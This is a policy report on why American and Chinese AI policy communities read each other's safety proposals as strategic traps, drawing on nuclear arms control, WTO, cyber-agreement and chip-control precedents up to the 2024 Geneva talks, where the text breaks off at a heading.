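# Distrust between American and Chinese AI policy communities: why safety talks are read as a strategic trap

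## Who the two communities are and why a safety offer is ambiguous

American and Chinese officials and scholars have been discussing the dangers of artificial intelligence since at least 2019, and many on each side suspect the other of raising the subject for gain. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Chinese officials "naturally" take any American initiative to restrict a capability for "a trap". *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by Chris McGuire, who served in the same White House, expresses a similar suspicion that Beijing sees safety talks as a chance to obtain the technology it needs to catch up. Sullivan was describing Chinese officials' view of American offers, while McGuire was giving his own view of Chinese ones. Both views are examples of what this report calls the trap reading,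 the belief that a rival makes a safety proposal to gain an advantage, even if the proposal would also improve safety.

The proposals mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan calls the two countries the world's only AI superpowers. US export controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to McGuire, Chinese companies and leaders describe these controls as the biggest single constraint on their AI development. The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then largely left the subject off their common agenda for two years.

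In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a standing dialogue and on an incident channel through which each would warn the other of serious AI incidents. They gave the dialogue different names. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both announcements, in which the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Super intelligence is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title does not limit the talks to AI that is smarter than people.

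### The two policy communities

A country's AI policy community consists of the officials, advisers, think-tank analysts, academics and company policy staff who shape its position on AI. Very few of them can commit the government to anything.

The foreign ministry is the most regular official voice on the Chinese side. Its department for North America and Oceania led the delegation to Geneva, supported by the science, planning, internet and industry authorities, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. By September 2026 a different part of the state had taken over. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the New York trade talks where the two sides also discussed AI, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported, and the commerce ministry announced the result.

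Among the research institutes around the ministries, two appear in almost every exchange with Americans: the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected essays and interviews from both around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, with the caution that such views are not official policy but help to shape the domestic debate. State media are closer to the leadership. Just before the visit, the official newspaper *People's Daily* named AI safety among the challenges that China and the United States share, which an outsider can fairly take as a sign of what the leadership was prepared to hear.

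The scholars do not simply speak for the government. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a "world of ideas" that supplies much of the framing for Chinese policy, and companies that work under state constraints but make some of their own decisions. Some of the institutions are also new, and their role is unclear. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as the counterpart of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers found little public reporting on it.

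The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the US delegation to Geneva. In 2026 the Treasury took the lead under Secretary Scott Bessent, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer beside him. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it, tests models, including Chinese ones. Sullivan points out that competing private firms drive American AI development, so no American official controls the technology under negotiation the way a defence ministry controls missiles. Bessent said in May 2026 that everything Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had done with the government on safety was voluntary.

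American think tanks supply much of the argument, and they disagree. McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants a narrow dialogue combined with tighter export controls. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, urges the two governments to discuss pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. Neither speaks for the administration, and the Council states on McGuire's page that it takes no institutional positions.

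Analysts are also an unreliable guide to what the administration will do next. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. In the same article, a senior official said the White House wanted to open a channel, and within days the two presidents agreed to a dialogue.

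Even top American officials have not been consistent about AI guardrails. In interviews from the May summit, reprinted by Geopolitechs, Bessent said that the two countries would discuss guardrails and set up a protocol on best practices, while Trump said he wanted some guardrails but found it "a little hard" to propose them "when we are competing with each other". In November 2026 Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the meeting. Officials in Beijing have to decide which of these statements represent Washington's offer.

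The move from diplomats to trade negotiators also affects whether safety talks are read as a trap. AI is now negotiated alongside tariffs and chips, which makes it more likely that Washington would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Greer said after the New York talks that export controls had not been on the agenda for AI, The Business Times reported in *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Still, negotiators who trade concessions on other issues will find it hard to persuade anyone that a safety commitment is not a concession too.

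### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort such meetings by who attends. Track 1 talks are between governments, such as those in Geneva in 2024 and New York in 2026. Track 2 talks involve only non-officials. Track 1.5 talks include both, with officials attending in a private capacity. At a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing on 25 August 2026, Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met an American group that included the Asia Society. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists the dialogue's subjects as political trust, trade and AI.

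CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, started the longest-running Track 2 on AI and security in October 2019. It had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part for Brookings, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that participants can try out ideas about which policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". Officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of dialogue on one question, and they can use what they like from the outcome and ignore the rest.

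If a government can disown a proposal made in non-official talks, the proposal is not a government offer. Participants in these talks also vary in how close they are to government. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) noted that the Americans and Chinese who met there in the week of the Geneva talks had close government ties. Former officials also took part in the Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and a Chinese partner convened in Beijing in October 2025. A listener may wonder whether a retired vice-minister is giving a personal view or passing on a government message, and the format exists partly so that nobody has to say which.

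In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) warn that a well-meant meeting could hurt a country that joins it. Participants might pass on knowledge of how to build more capable systems, or reveal how capable their country's systems already are. The first risk is hard to avoid, even with goodwill, because some safety techniques also improve the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model toward the ones they prefer, makes a model safer by making it easier to steer, which also makes it more useful, including to a rival's military.

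Some Chinese experts suspect that joint testing of frontier models could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies, because it may require access to training data, model weights and code, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*.

### What anquan does to a conversation about "AI safety"

Chinese uses one word, anquan (安全), for both safety against accidents and security against enemies. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All anquan Is the Same"), Xingyu Zhao (2026) of Wuhan University explains how this can mislead engineers. Zhao uses a distinction from the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which safety concerns the harm a system might do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm that threats in the surroundings might do to the system. The two require different evidence. Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers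 claim to have covered every identified hazard. An attacker bypasses the signature check on software updates and changes the threshold at which the car registers an obstacle. If the review documents describe this only as an anquan problem, reviewers may recheck the hazard analysis and never ask for a threat model.

Zhao proposes that technical writers keep anquan for safety and use anbao (安保), a word familiar from guards and protective details, for security, but concedes that laws and national standards already use anquan for both. Officials translating Chinese texts therefore use both English words. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has "safety" in its English title and lists equal emphasis on "development and security" among its first principles. The distinction can also be lost when English is translated into Chinese. Britain renamed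 its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and a Chinese reader who sees both words as anquan would not notice the change.

The word has a political meaning as well as a technical one. Decoding China's *Security* explains that official usage has a single term for national security and state security, and that it refers first to protecting the Communist Party's rule. Alex Colville of the China Media Project examined what this means for AI in a standard that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in March 2025. The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it every month and guard against 31 risks, the first of which are violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity. When Colville asked chatbots from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur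 culture, neither named any.

Colville was arguing against the more hopeful view of Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They had found that Chinese thinking on "AI safety" was coming to include the catastrophic risks that worry researchers abroad, and Singer cited a pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville answers that ten of the 17 also contributed to the standard. The two findings are compatible, since a list of 31 risks can include both kinds, and Colville grants that some of the 31 match international practice. But the pledge doesn't establish which kind its signatories would put first if the two competed for money or attention.

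Geopolitechs' writer, who has sat in several Track 2 meetings, describes the effect on talks. When asked about AI safety, the Americans talk about frontier models, deception and loss of control, while the Chinese participants talk about content rules, the filing of models with regulators, copyright and American chip restrictions. An American who hears chips raised as a safety issue concludes that the other side has changed the subject, but a foreign government's control over the chip supply may be directly relevant to someone who thinks in terms of anquan.

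The vocabulary is only partly to blame. Zhao is clear that Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security, and a delegation that wanted to talk about runaway models could do so. Americans blur the line too. Bessent, for example, proposed the notification mechanism for "national security incidents". But when both sides sign a sentence about "AI safety", the shared phrase is poor evidence that they have agreed to the same thing. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, includes a dialogue on terminology in her list of modest first steps.

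### How the form of a limit decides who gains

Even if the words are clear and both sides want a limit on frontier AI, they still have to choose which limit, and that choice determines how the gains are divided between them.

In this example, the United States leads China by eight months. That is McGuire's figure, and CAISI reportedly reached the same one for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, while the research institute Epoch AI estimates about seven months on average. The example also assumes that both countries advance at equal speed and comply fully with whatever they sign. Capability is measured in months of progress, with the follower starting at 0 and the leader at 8.

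| Arrangement | Start | After 6 months | After 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | leader 8, follower 0 | leader 14, follower 6 | leader 16, follower 8 |
| Six-month freeze for both, then normal progress | leader 8, follower 0 | leader 8, follower 0 | leader 10, follower 2 |
| Ceiling at the leader's present level | leader 8, follower 0 | leader 8, follower 6 | leader 8, follower 8 |

A six-month freeze leaves the follower still eight months behind. A ceiling makes the leader wait while the follower catches up, which takes eight months. Someone worried only about the danger of models above level 8 might accept either. But a follower will suspect the freeze because it looks like a way to lock in the other side's lead, and a leader will suspect the ceiling because it eliminates that lead.

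If both sides moved at the same speed, the gap would stay at eight months with or without a freeze, so the follower has reason to object only if it expects to narrow the gap. Many in China do expect that, and according to Geopolitechs, most studies show the gap narrowing. One possible reason is distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to reproduce some of its abilities. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, though it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this.

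The assumption that both sides comply matters even more. If the follower secretly keeps working through a six-month freeze, the gap shrinks from eight months to two, and if the leader does, it grows to fourteen. Each side can therefore imagine being ruined by the other's cheating, and Sullivan concedes that algorithms would be harder to inspect than missiles and warheads.

The United States would lose just as much ground by going first. If American regulators held back their own companies' models for six months while Chinese developers carried on, the gap would again shrink to two months. Geopolitechs infers that if Washington moved toward compulsory review before release, it would want China to adopt something similar, so that the United States was not the only one slowing down. That inference is reasonable, but a Chinese official could not tell from the request alone whether Washington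 feared catastrophe or losing its lead, because either fear would lead it to ask China to slow down too.

### What an offer can reveal about the person making it

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, can help us think about how much an offer should change the mind of someone who suspects a trap. All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

An observer gives a 30% chance that the proposer is sincere and 70% that the proposer is strategic, in other words after an advantage. A sincere proposer would make the offer with probability 0.8. A strategic one would make it with probability 0.6, since offering talks is cheap and looks good. Once the offer arrives, the chance that the proposer is sincere is

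(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36%.

The observer has moved only six points. This is reasonable because both types of proposer behave in much the same way, so the offer is weak evidence of which type made it.

Now let the offer come with binding limits at home, on the proposer's own companies. A sincere proposer does this with probability 0.6 and a strategic one with probability 0.1, because the limits hurt. Starting again from 30%,

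(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%.

If the observer knows that the proposer could have added limits and did not, the same numbers give a bare offer a probability of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 from the sincere type and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from the strategic type. Belief in sincerity then falls to 0.06 / 0.41, or about 15%. A proposal without any sacrifice can leave the proposer worse off than making no proposal.

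Some Chinese participants in Track 2 talks argue that if Washington really fears frontier AI, it should first strengthen its own rules instead of racing ahead. American deregulation from 2025 gave them a reason to see its safety offers as words unsupported by action at home. American participants reply that California has a frontier AI law and that existing consumer protection rules already apply. Americans can doubt China's offers on similar grounds. China does bind its developers, but to an American observer, rules about national unity are weak evidence that Beijing fears losing control of AI, because a government seeking only strategic advantage would have written them anyway.

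Opening beliefs matter more than the model suggests. An observer who starts at 5% reaches only 24% after the costly offer. Observers may also disagree about how costly the offer is. If Chinese analysts think the next administration could repeal the limits, they might put the probability that a strategic proposer would make the offer at 0.4 instead of 0.1, which would lower their belief that the offer is sincere from 72% to 39%. The model also assumes a single proposer, but real proposals come from divided communities in which some people may be sincere and others not. Finally, even a sincere offer can favor one side, since a freeze would still leave the follower eight months behind.

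An offer of safety talks can be sincere and self-serving at once. Sullivan pressed for talks on AI risk and writes that he also worked hard to keep the American lead. The "Sullivan doctrine" aimed to stay several generations ahead of China in chips and AI, according to The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*. He sees no contradiction, and there need not be one, but a Chinese official could see both facts when the invitation came. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 former American officials defended the renewed dialogue by arguing that it would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible argument to make to sceptics in Washington, but people in Beijing can read it too. Edelman treats such motives as normal. He says the Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua has lasted seven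 years in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

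## Arms control, cyber and trade precedents before 2023

More than fifty years before the first talks on AI, Chinese officials accused Washington of using a safety treaty to hold China back. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but let all three keep testing underground. China was still building its first bomb. On 31 July its government refused to join, calling the treaty a "dirty fraud", in the translation that Taiwan Today printed. It repeated the charge in *The Atomic Bomb* (1964), its statement on the day of China's first nuclear test, accusing the three powers of trying to keep their nuclear monopoly and "tie the hands of all peace-loving countries".

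The accusation had some basis. Wu (2025) writes in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* that the three powers tried to bring China into the treaty to stop it from developing nuclear weapons. The Kennedy administration was open about the link. China's official news agency complained that Washington wanted to tie any test ban to the question of proliferation, the New Zealand Press Association reported in *China Claims Split Is Helping U.S*. But the treaty was also a safety measure, because it reduced radioactive fallout for everyone, including people in China.

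Other governments suspected China's own proposals in the same way. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recounts in *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* that, instead of the partial ban, China wanted all countries to destroy their nuclear weapons, close their foreign bases and stop every kind of test. An Indian official judged that Beijing supported disarmament "strictly for tactical reasons". Sinha (1964), in *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*, argued that China had called for a nuclear-free zone in Asia to keep American missiles out of Japan and South Korea while China itself had no bomb, and that it had never promised not to build one. Sinha was not neutral, since India had lost a border war to China in 1962. But he quoted a letter of June 1963 in which the Chinese Communist Party said it proposed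 general disarmament to expose and combat the imperialists' military build-up.

By 1966, China could see a trick even in an American idea that matched its own policy. China had promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. When an American ambassador asked whether it would consider a mutual no-first-use promise in connection with the test ban, the *People's Daily* called the idea "a fraud" meant to draw China into the treaty, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Limited Test Ban*.

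A cap on frontier AI could put China in a position similar to the one it faced under the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty, because the country with less experience would have to stop while it was still behind. But the United States has more leverage now. In 1963 it needed China's signature and did not get it, and China tested a bomb fifteen months later. The United States can restrict chip sales without China's agreement, so Chinese officials can refuse a proposed cap but not the chip restrictions.

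### The treaties China later joined

China did accept nuclear limits later. In 1992 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had long called discriminatory. The treaty recognises only countries that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so China's 1964 test gave it that favoured status. In 1996 the Chinese government halted its tests, called for a "fair, reasonable and verifiable" ban on all testing, and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that September. By then the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45, by Wu's count, and the ban locked Chinese warhead design at a lower technical level. Wu says the long series of test ban proposals reinforced a belief in China that the superpowers test until they have enough and then write restrictions for everyone else.

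China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, when it had conducted about a thousand fewer nuclear tests than the United States. This is evidence against the view that China will never accept a limit while it is behind. Neither country had ratified the treaty by 2023, but both had stopped testing.

Chinese strategists could accept that gap because they did not think they had to match the American arsenal. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, written by 35 military scholars for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), held that nuclear weapons deter by their "inherent nature", regardless of the two forces' relative strength. Kulacki (2015) translated its main passages in *The Chinese Military Updates China's Nuclear Strategy*. On this view, a country needs only enough warheads to survive a first strike and retaliate. "Enough" is much harder to define for AI,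 where companies compete for customers and armed forces compete for an advantage that may last only months.

### Arms control as "struggle"

McGuire argues that Beijing would treat any agreement to limit its AI as arms control. This is a reasonable expectation because the Chinese government's white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), covers AI along with outer space and cyberspace. McGuire also reports that leading PLA strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages.

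*The Science of Military Strategy* credits arms control with preserving stability, helping to prevent nuclear war and saving money, but also calls it "an important means of fighting for and protecting nuclear superiority", especially for the large nuclear nations. It says that arms control suits China's policy and that China should take on its share of the responsibility. It uses the word "struggle" for the whole process, including China's own part in it, so a Chinese negotiator can regard talks as a contest and still want to attend them.

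The advice that follows better supports McGuire's pessimism. The authors warn China not to "act hastily" if it has misjudged its opponents' motives or cannot estimate the consequences, and they want it to build up its forces to gain the initiative in later negotiations. Applied to AI, that would mean catching up first and negotiating afterwards. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, sees this pattern in China's nuclear build-up and thinks it is a closer parallel to the AI race than Cold War arms control. Wu cites estimates that the Chinese stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025.

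McGuire also claims that strategists in PLA writing blame Soviet concessions in arms control talks for weakening Moscow. Ge Jun, a PLA officer, comes close to this in his 2016 article *A Review of U.S.-USSR Confidence-Building Measures During the Cold War*, which says that Mikhail Gorbachev's "excessive concessions" weakened the Soviet Union's status as a superpower. But only one of the four concessions Ge lists was about strategic arms: Moscow agreed to negotiate cuts in offensive weapons separately from the American missile defence programme. The others were withdrawal from Europe, retreat from the third world, and Gorbachev's habit of considering American reactions first when he handled domestic questions.

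Ge concludes that China should build confidence with the United States, provided that the two sides' concessions are roughly equal. He credits a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea with making dangerous encounters between the American and Soviet navies rarer and milder. He also thinks that American sales of grain and machinery to the Soviet Union in 1971 helped bring about the first summit, whereas McGuire wants to keep AI talks well away from the chip trade. Ge warns that a government can escape a treaty's limits by reinterpreting it, as the Reagan administration did when it adopted a "broad interpretation" of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A term such as "frontier model" would be easier to reinterpret than the language of that treaty.

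American scholars have described their own country's arms control in terms a PLA author would recognise. Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) finds that both superpowers used "strategic stability" to justify their aims in the arms reduction talks of the 1980s and early 1990s, and that Washington's version won and shifted the nuclear balance in its favour. Cameron's earlier essay *What History Can Teach* (2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control to prevent war by containing challenges to their joint dominance, which is close to what Beijing alleged in 1963. Maurer's *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018) makes the case for arms control as a source of American competitive advantage.

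McGuire attributes Chinese scepticism partly to Chinese leaders having no experience like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which American and Soviet leaders signed a hotline agreement and the test ban within a year. Wu's history complicates this explanation, because China faced American nuclear threats in the Korean War and in two crises over Taiwan, and a Soviet one in 1969. Its leaders concluded from being threatened that they needed a bomb.

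Wu, who teaches at Tsinghua University, wants China to change its approach to arms control. In *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025), he describes a national tradition of putting military capability and secrecy before reassurance, which faces new challenges as China's arsenal grows. In a Chinese-language article, *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, he draws lessons from the American and Soviet negotiations, including regular dialogue and openness about military modernisation. But he thinks American pressure only confirms the belief that arms control is a political tool, citing the first Trump administration's attempt to shame China into talks in 2020.

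### Cheating, trade and the 2015 cyber agreement

American sceptics also argue from arms control, using examples in which the honest party loses. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cited two. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of five powers, but Japan withdrew in 1934 and built freely after the others had planned their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

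R Street blames the failures of the interwar naval limits and the biological weapons ban on the difficulty of verification and on how little countries lose by defecting. Poor verification explains only the failure of the biological weapons ban, since battleships are easy to count and Japan left the naval treaties openly. An AI limit would be more like the biological weapons ban, because inspectors would struggle to tell a compliant research programme from one breaking the rules.

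The trade grievance is broader and affected far more Americans. China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. It promised to cut tariffs, open service industries, protect intellectual property and stop requiring foreign firms to hand over technology as a condition of investing. The United States made China's normal trade status permanent, ending Washington's annual review of it. President Bill Clinton had argued that membership would make China more open politically as well as economically.

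China lowered its average tariff from 15.3% in 2001 to 9.8% in 2010, according to its government. The American goods trade deficit with China rose from about $83 billion in 2001 to about $419 billion in 2018, according to the US Census Bureau. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and other economists estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated between 2.0 and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011. In January 2018 the US Trade Representative told Congress that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry into the World Trade Organization on terms that failed to produce an open, market-oriented economy.

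These figures don't measure bad faith, because imports can rise and factories can close even if every member keeps its promises. American consumers also gained from cheaper goods. The complaint about bad faith rests on subsidies, pressure to transfer technology and weak protection of intellectual property, which tariff schedules barely covered. A commentator in The Diplomat (2021) went further and treated trade as a strategic trap, claiming that China had hidden its geopolitical ambitions to win concessions from the United States and Europe.

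People who remember the WTO this way are likely to distrust a deal that trades chips for safety, because the United States would again deliver something concrete and wait for China to change its behaviour. Washington can stop issuing chip licences at any time, whereas WTO membership is permanent. But it cannot recall the chips already sold or the models that Chinese companies have trained on them.

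In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. American officials had always maintained that they did not steal secrets for American companies, so by their own account the promise did not require them to change anything. Some Chinese officers saw rule-making for cyberspace as a contest. Three months after the agreement, General Hao Yeli described it as "great powers playing a chess game of interests", as quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order*.

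Kimmel calls the agreement "short-lived and unenforceable", though "unenforceable" is easier to defend than "short-lived". In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that active intrusions by 72 groups it suspected of being based in China had fallen from more than 60 in a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. The agreement can't explain the whole decline, which began in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement and soon after the United States had indicted five PLA officers for hacking. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China was well outside the agreement's terms, although he granted that attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015. Many in Washington forgot that drop and remembered only that China had violated the agreement.

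The 2015 wording would cause the same trouble in an AI agreement. Kimmel observes that neither side trusts the other to judge "intent", and a government can always deny that it "knowingly" supported a private company. The White House's April 2026 accusation about distillation did not blame the Chinese government, so the 2015 wording would not have covered it. Violations of an AI agreement would also be harder to detect, because a company can discover a break-in on its network and complain about it, but outsiders may never notice that a laboratory has trained a model it promised not to train.

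### Crisis lines that failed in a crisis

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China responded by suspending climate talks and several military and law enforcement dialogues with the United States. Kimmel notes that contacts had also shrunk after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001.

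Crisis communication also failed in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for emergencies, but the PLA did not connect the call. China's defence ministry said afterwards that the United States had used force against a civilian airship and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

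Many Americans concluded that Beijing treats communication as a favour it can withdraw. Suspending contact is one of Beijing's few quick ways to show displeasure without using force or hurting its own trade, but it makes a crisis line least reliable during a crisis. Kimmel warns that an AI hotline could also go unused if the incident were politically sensitive.

The balloon incident is an imperfect guide to how the two governments would handle an AI crisis. Both knew whose balloon it was and were arguing about blame. If AI agents attacked a power grid, neither government might know at first whether the other was behind it, so each would have a stronger reason to talk. The climate talks are a more discouraging comparison, because China suspended them over Taiwan even though climate change threatens both countries and has nothing to do with that dispute.

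### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced export controls that went well beyond its earlier restrictions on named Chinese companies. Sellers needed a licence to send China any chip that combined very high computing power with fast connections to other chips. This covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, the leading processors for training AI models. The department also restricted equipment for making advanced logic and memory chips, and required Americans to get a licence before supporting the most advanced Chinese chip factories. Some of the rules applied to chips made outside the United States with American technology.

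The department justified the rule by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to carry out surveillance that violated human rights. These are real uses, and an exporter can seldom tell whether a chip sold to a commercial data centre will end up serving the armed forces. But the same chips train chatbots and run online shops, so a rule that covered the whole country was bound to slow civilian AI as well.

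Chinese readers had another reason to doubt that the purpose of the controls was purely military. In a speech three weeks earlier, Sullivan had said that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing the controls to preserve its technological hegemony. In December 2022 China brought a complaint at the WTO, and the United States answered that national security was not a matter for trade judges. Each country now believed that the other had found a way around trade rules.

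Chinese analysts had come to see "security" as the official reason for denying China the hardware it needed to compete. The American officials who later spoke of AI safety came from the same government and often worked in the same offices, and Chinese uses one word, anquan, for both safety and security. Kimmel cites a 2026 accusation in Chinese state media that the United States was conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

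That suspicion predates the controls of October 2022. In 2013, the PLA authors whom Kulacki translated wrote that Washington was building alliances around Asia out of a "strategic need to contain China's rise". The controls gave people who already believed this a direct example in AI, and gave Chinese companies that had taken little interest in grand strategy a reason to listen to those people. But the controls do not prove that a later safety proposal has the same aim. They restrict China alone, whereas a mutual limit on dangerous models would also bind American companies.

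## The first official talks, 2023 and 2024

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed. The signatories wanted the pause to cover "all key actors" and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories would not.

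Americans who opposed the proposed six-month pause soon brought up China. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told an Australian newspaper in April that it would "simply benefit China". John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in May that if the United States stopped, "potential adversaries overseas" would not. They had a fair point, because the letter covered only models more powerful than GPT-4. No Chinese company had yet shown a model as good as GPT-4, so the pause would have constrained only a few Western laboratories. Chinese developers could have complied fully and spent the six months catching up.

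That might have made the letter popular in China, and Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed it. But Chinese companies had only just entered the race. Baidu had launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, six days before the letter appeared. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, argued that spring that failing to develop was the greatest threat to anquan. In April the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention both to developing artificial general intelligence and to preventing its risks. The same month, the internet regulator published draft rules for public chatbots that required a security assessment before release but set no limit on how powerful a model could be.

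Neither government adopted the pause, but the argument that slowing down helps China was already familiar in Washington before American and Chinese officials had met to discuss it.

### China's initiative, Bletchley and Woodside

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in China's Belt and Road programme. The US Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls the day before. The timing was probably a coincidence, but the drafters clearly had the original controls of October 2022 in mind. The initiative declares that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold others back, and objects to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain.

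Other passages, which call for AI to remain under human control and for testing according to the level of risk, would fit easily into an American policy document. A suspicious American could say that Beijing included them to win support for the passages about chips, and nothing in the text could disprove it. The initiative also gives the United Nations the central role in setting rules, which Geopolitechs contrasts with Washington's refusal to endorse a UN-centred approach. China can count on more support in the UN than in a club of rich democracies, so its preference serves its interests, as the American preference for smaller groups serves Washington's.

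Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Britain, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, repeated in his speech that countries of every size have equal rights to develop AI. On the second day a smaller group, including Britain and the United States, agreed that governments should help test new models before release. China had joined the general statement of concern but stayed out of this agreement on technical work, and the same thing would happen a year later.

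Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* lists this as one of the summit's three main agreements, alongside renewed contacts between the two militaries and a deal on the chemicals used to make fentanyl. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI. But in the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi told Biden that export controls were meant to contain China and deprive its people of their right to development. Any official Xi then sent to talk about AI would have felt obliged to make the same complaint.

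Tech Policy Press credits the unofficial (Track 2) dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua with helping to prepare for official talks. Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the first meeting.

### Geneva, 14 May 2024

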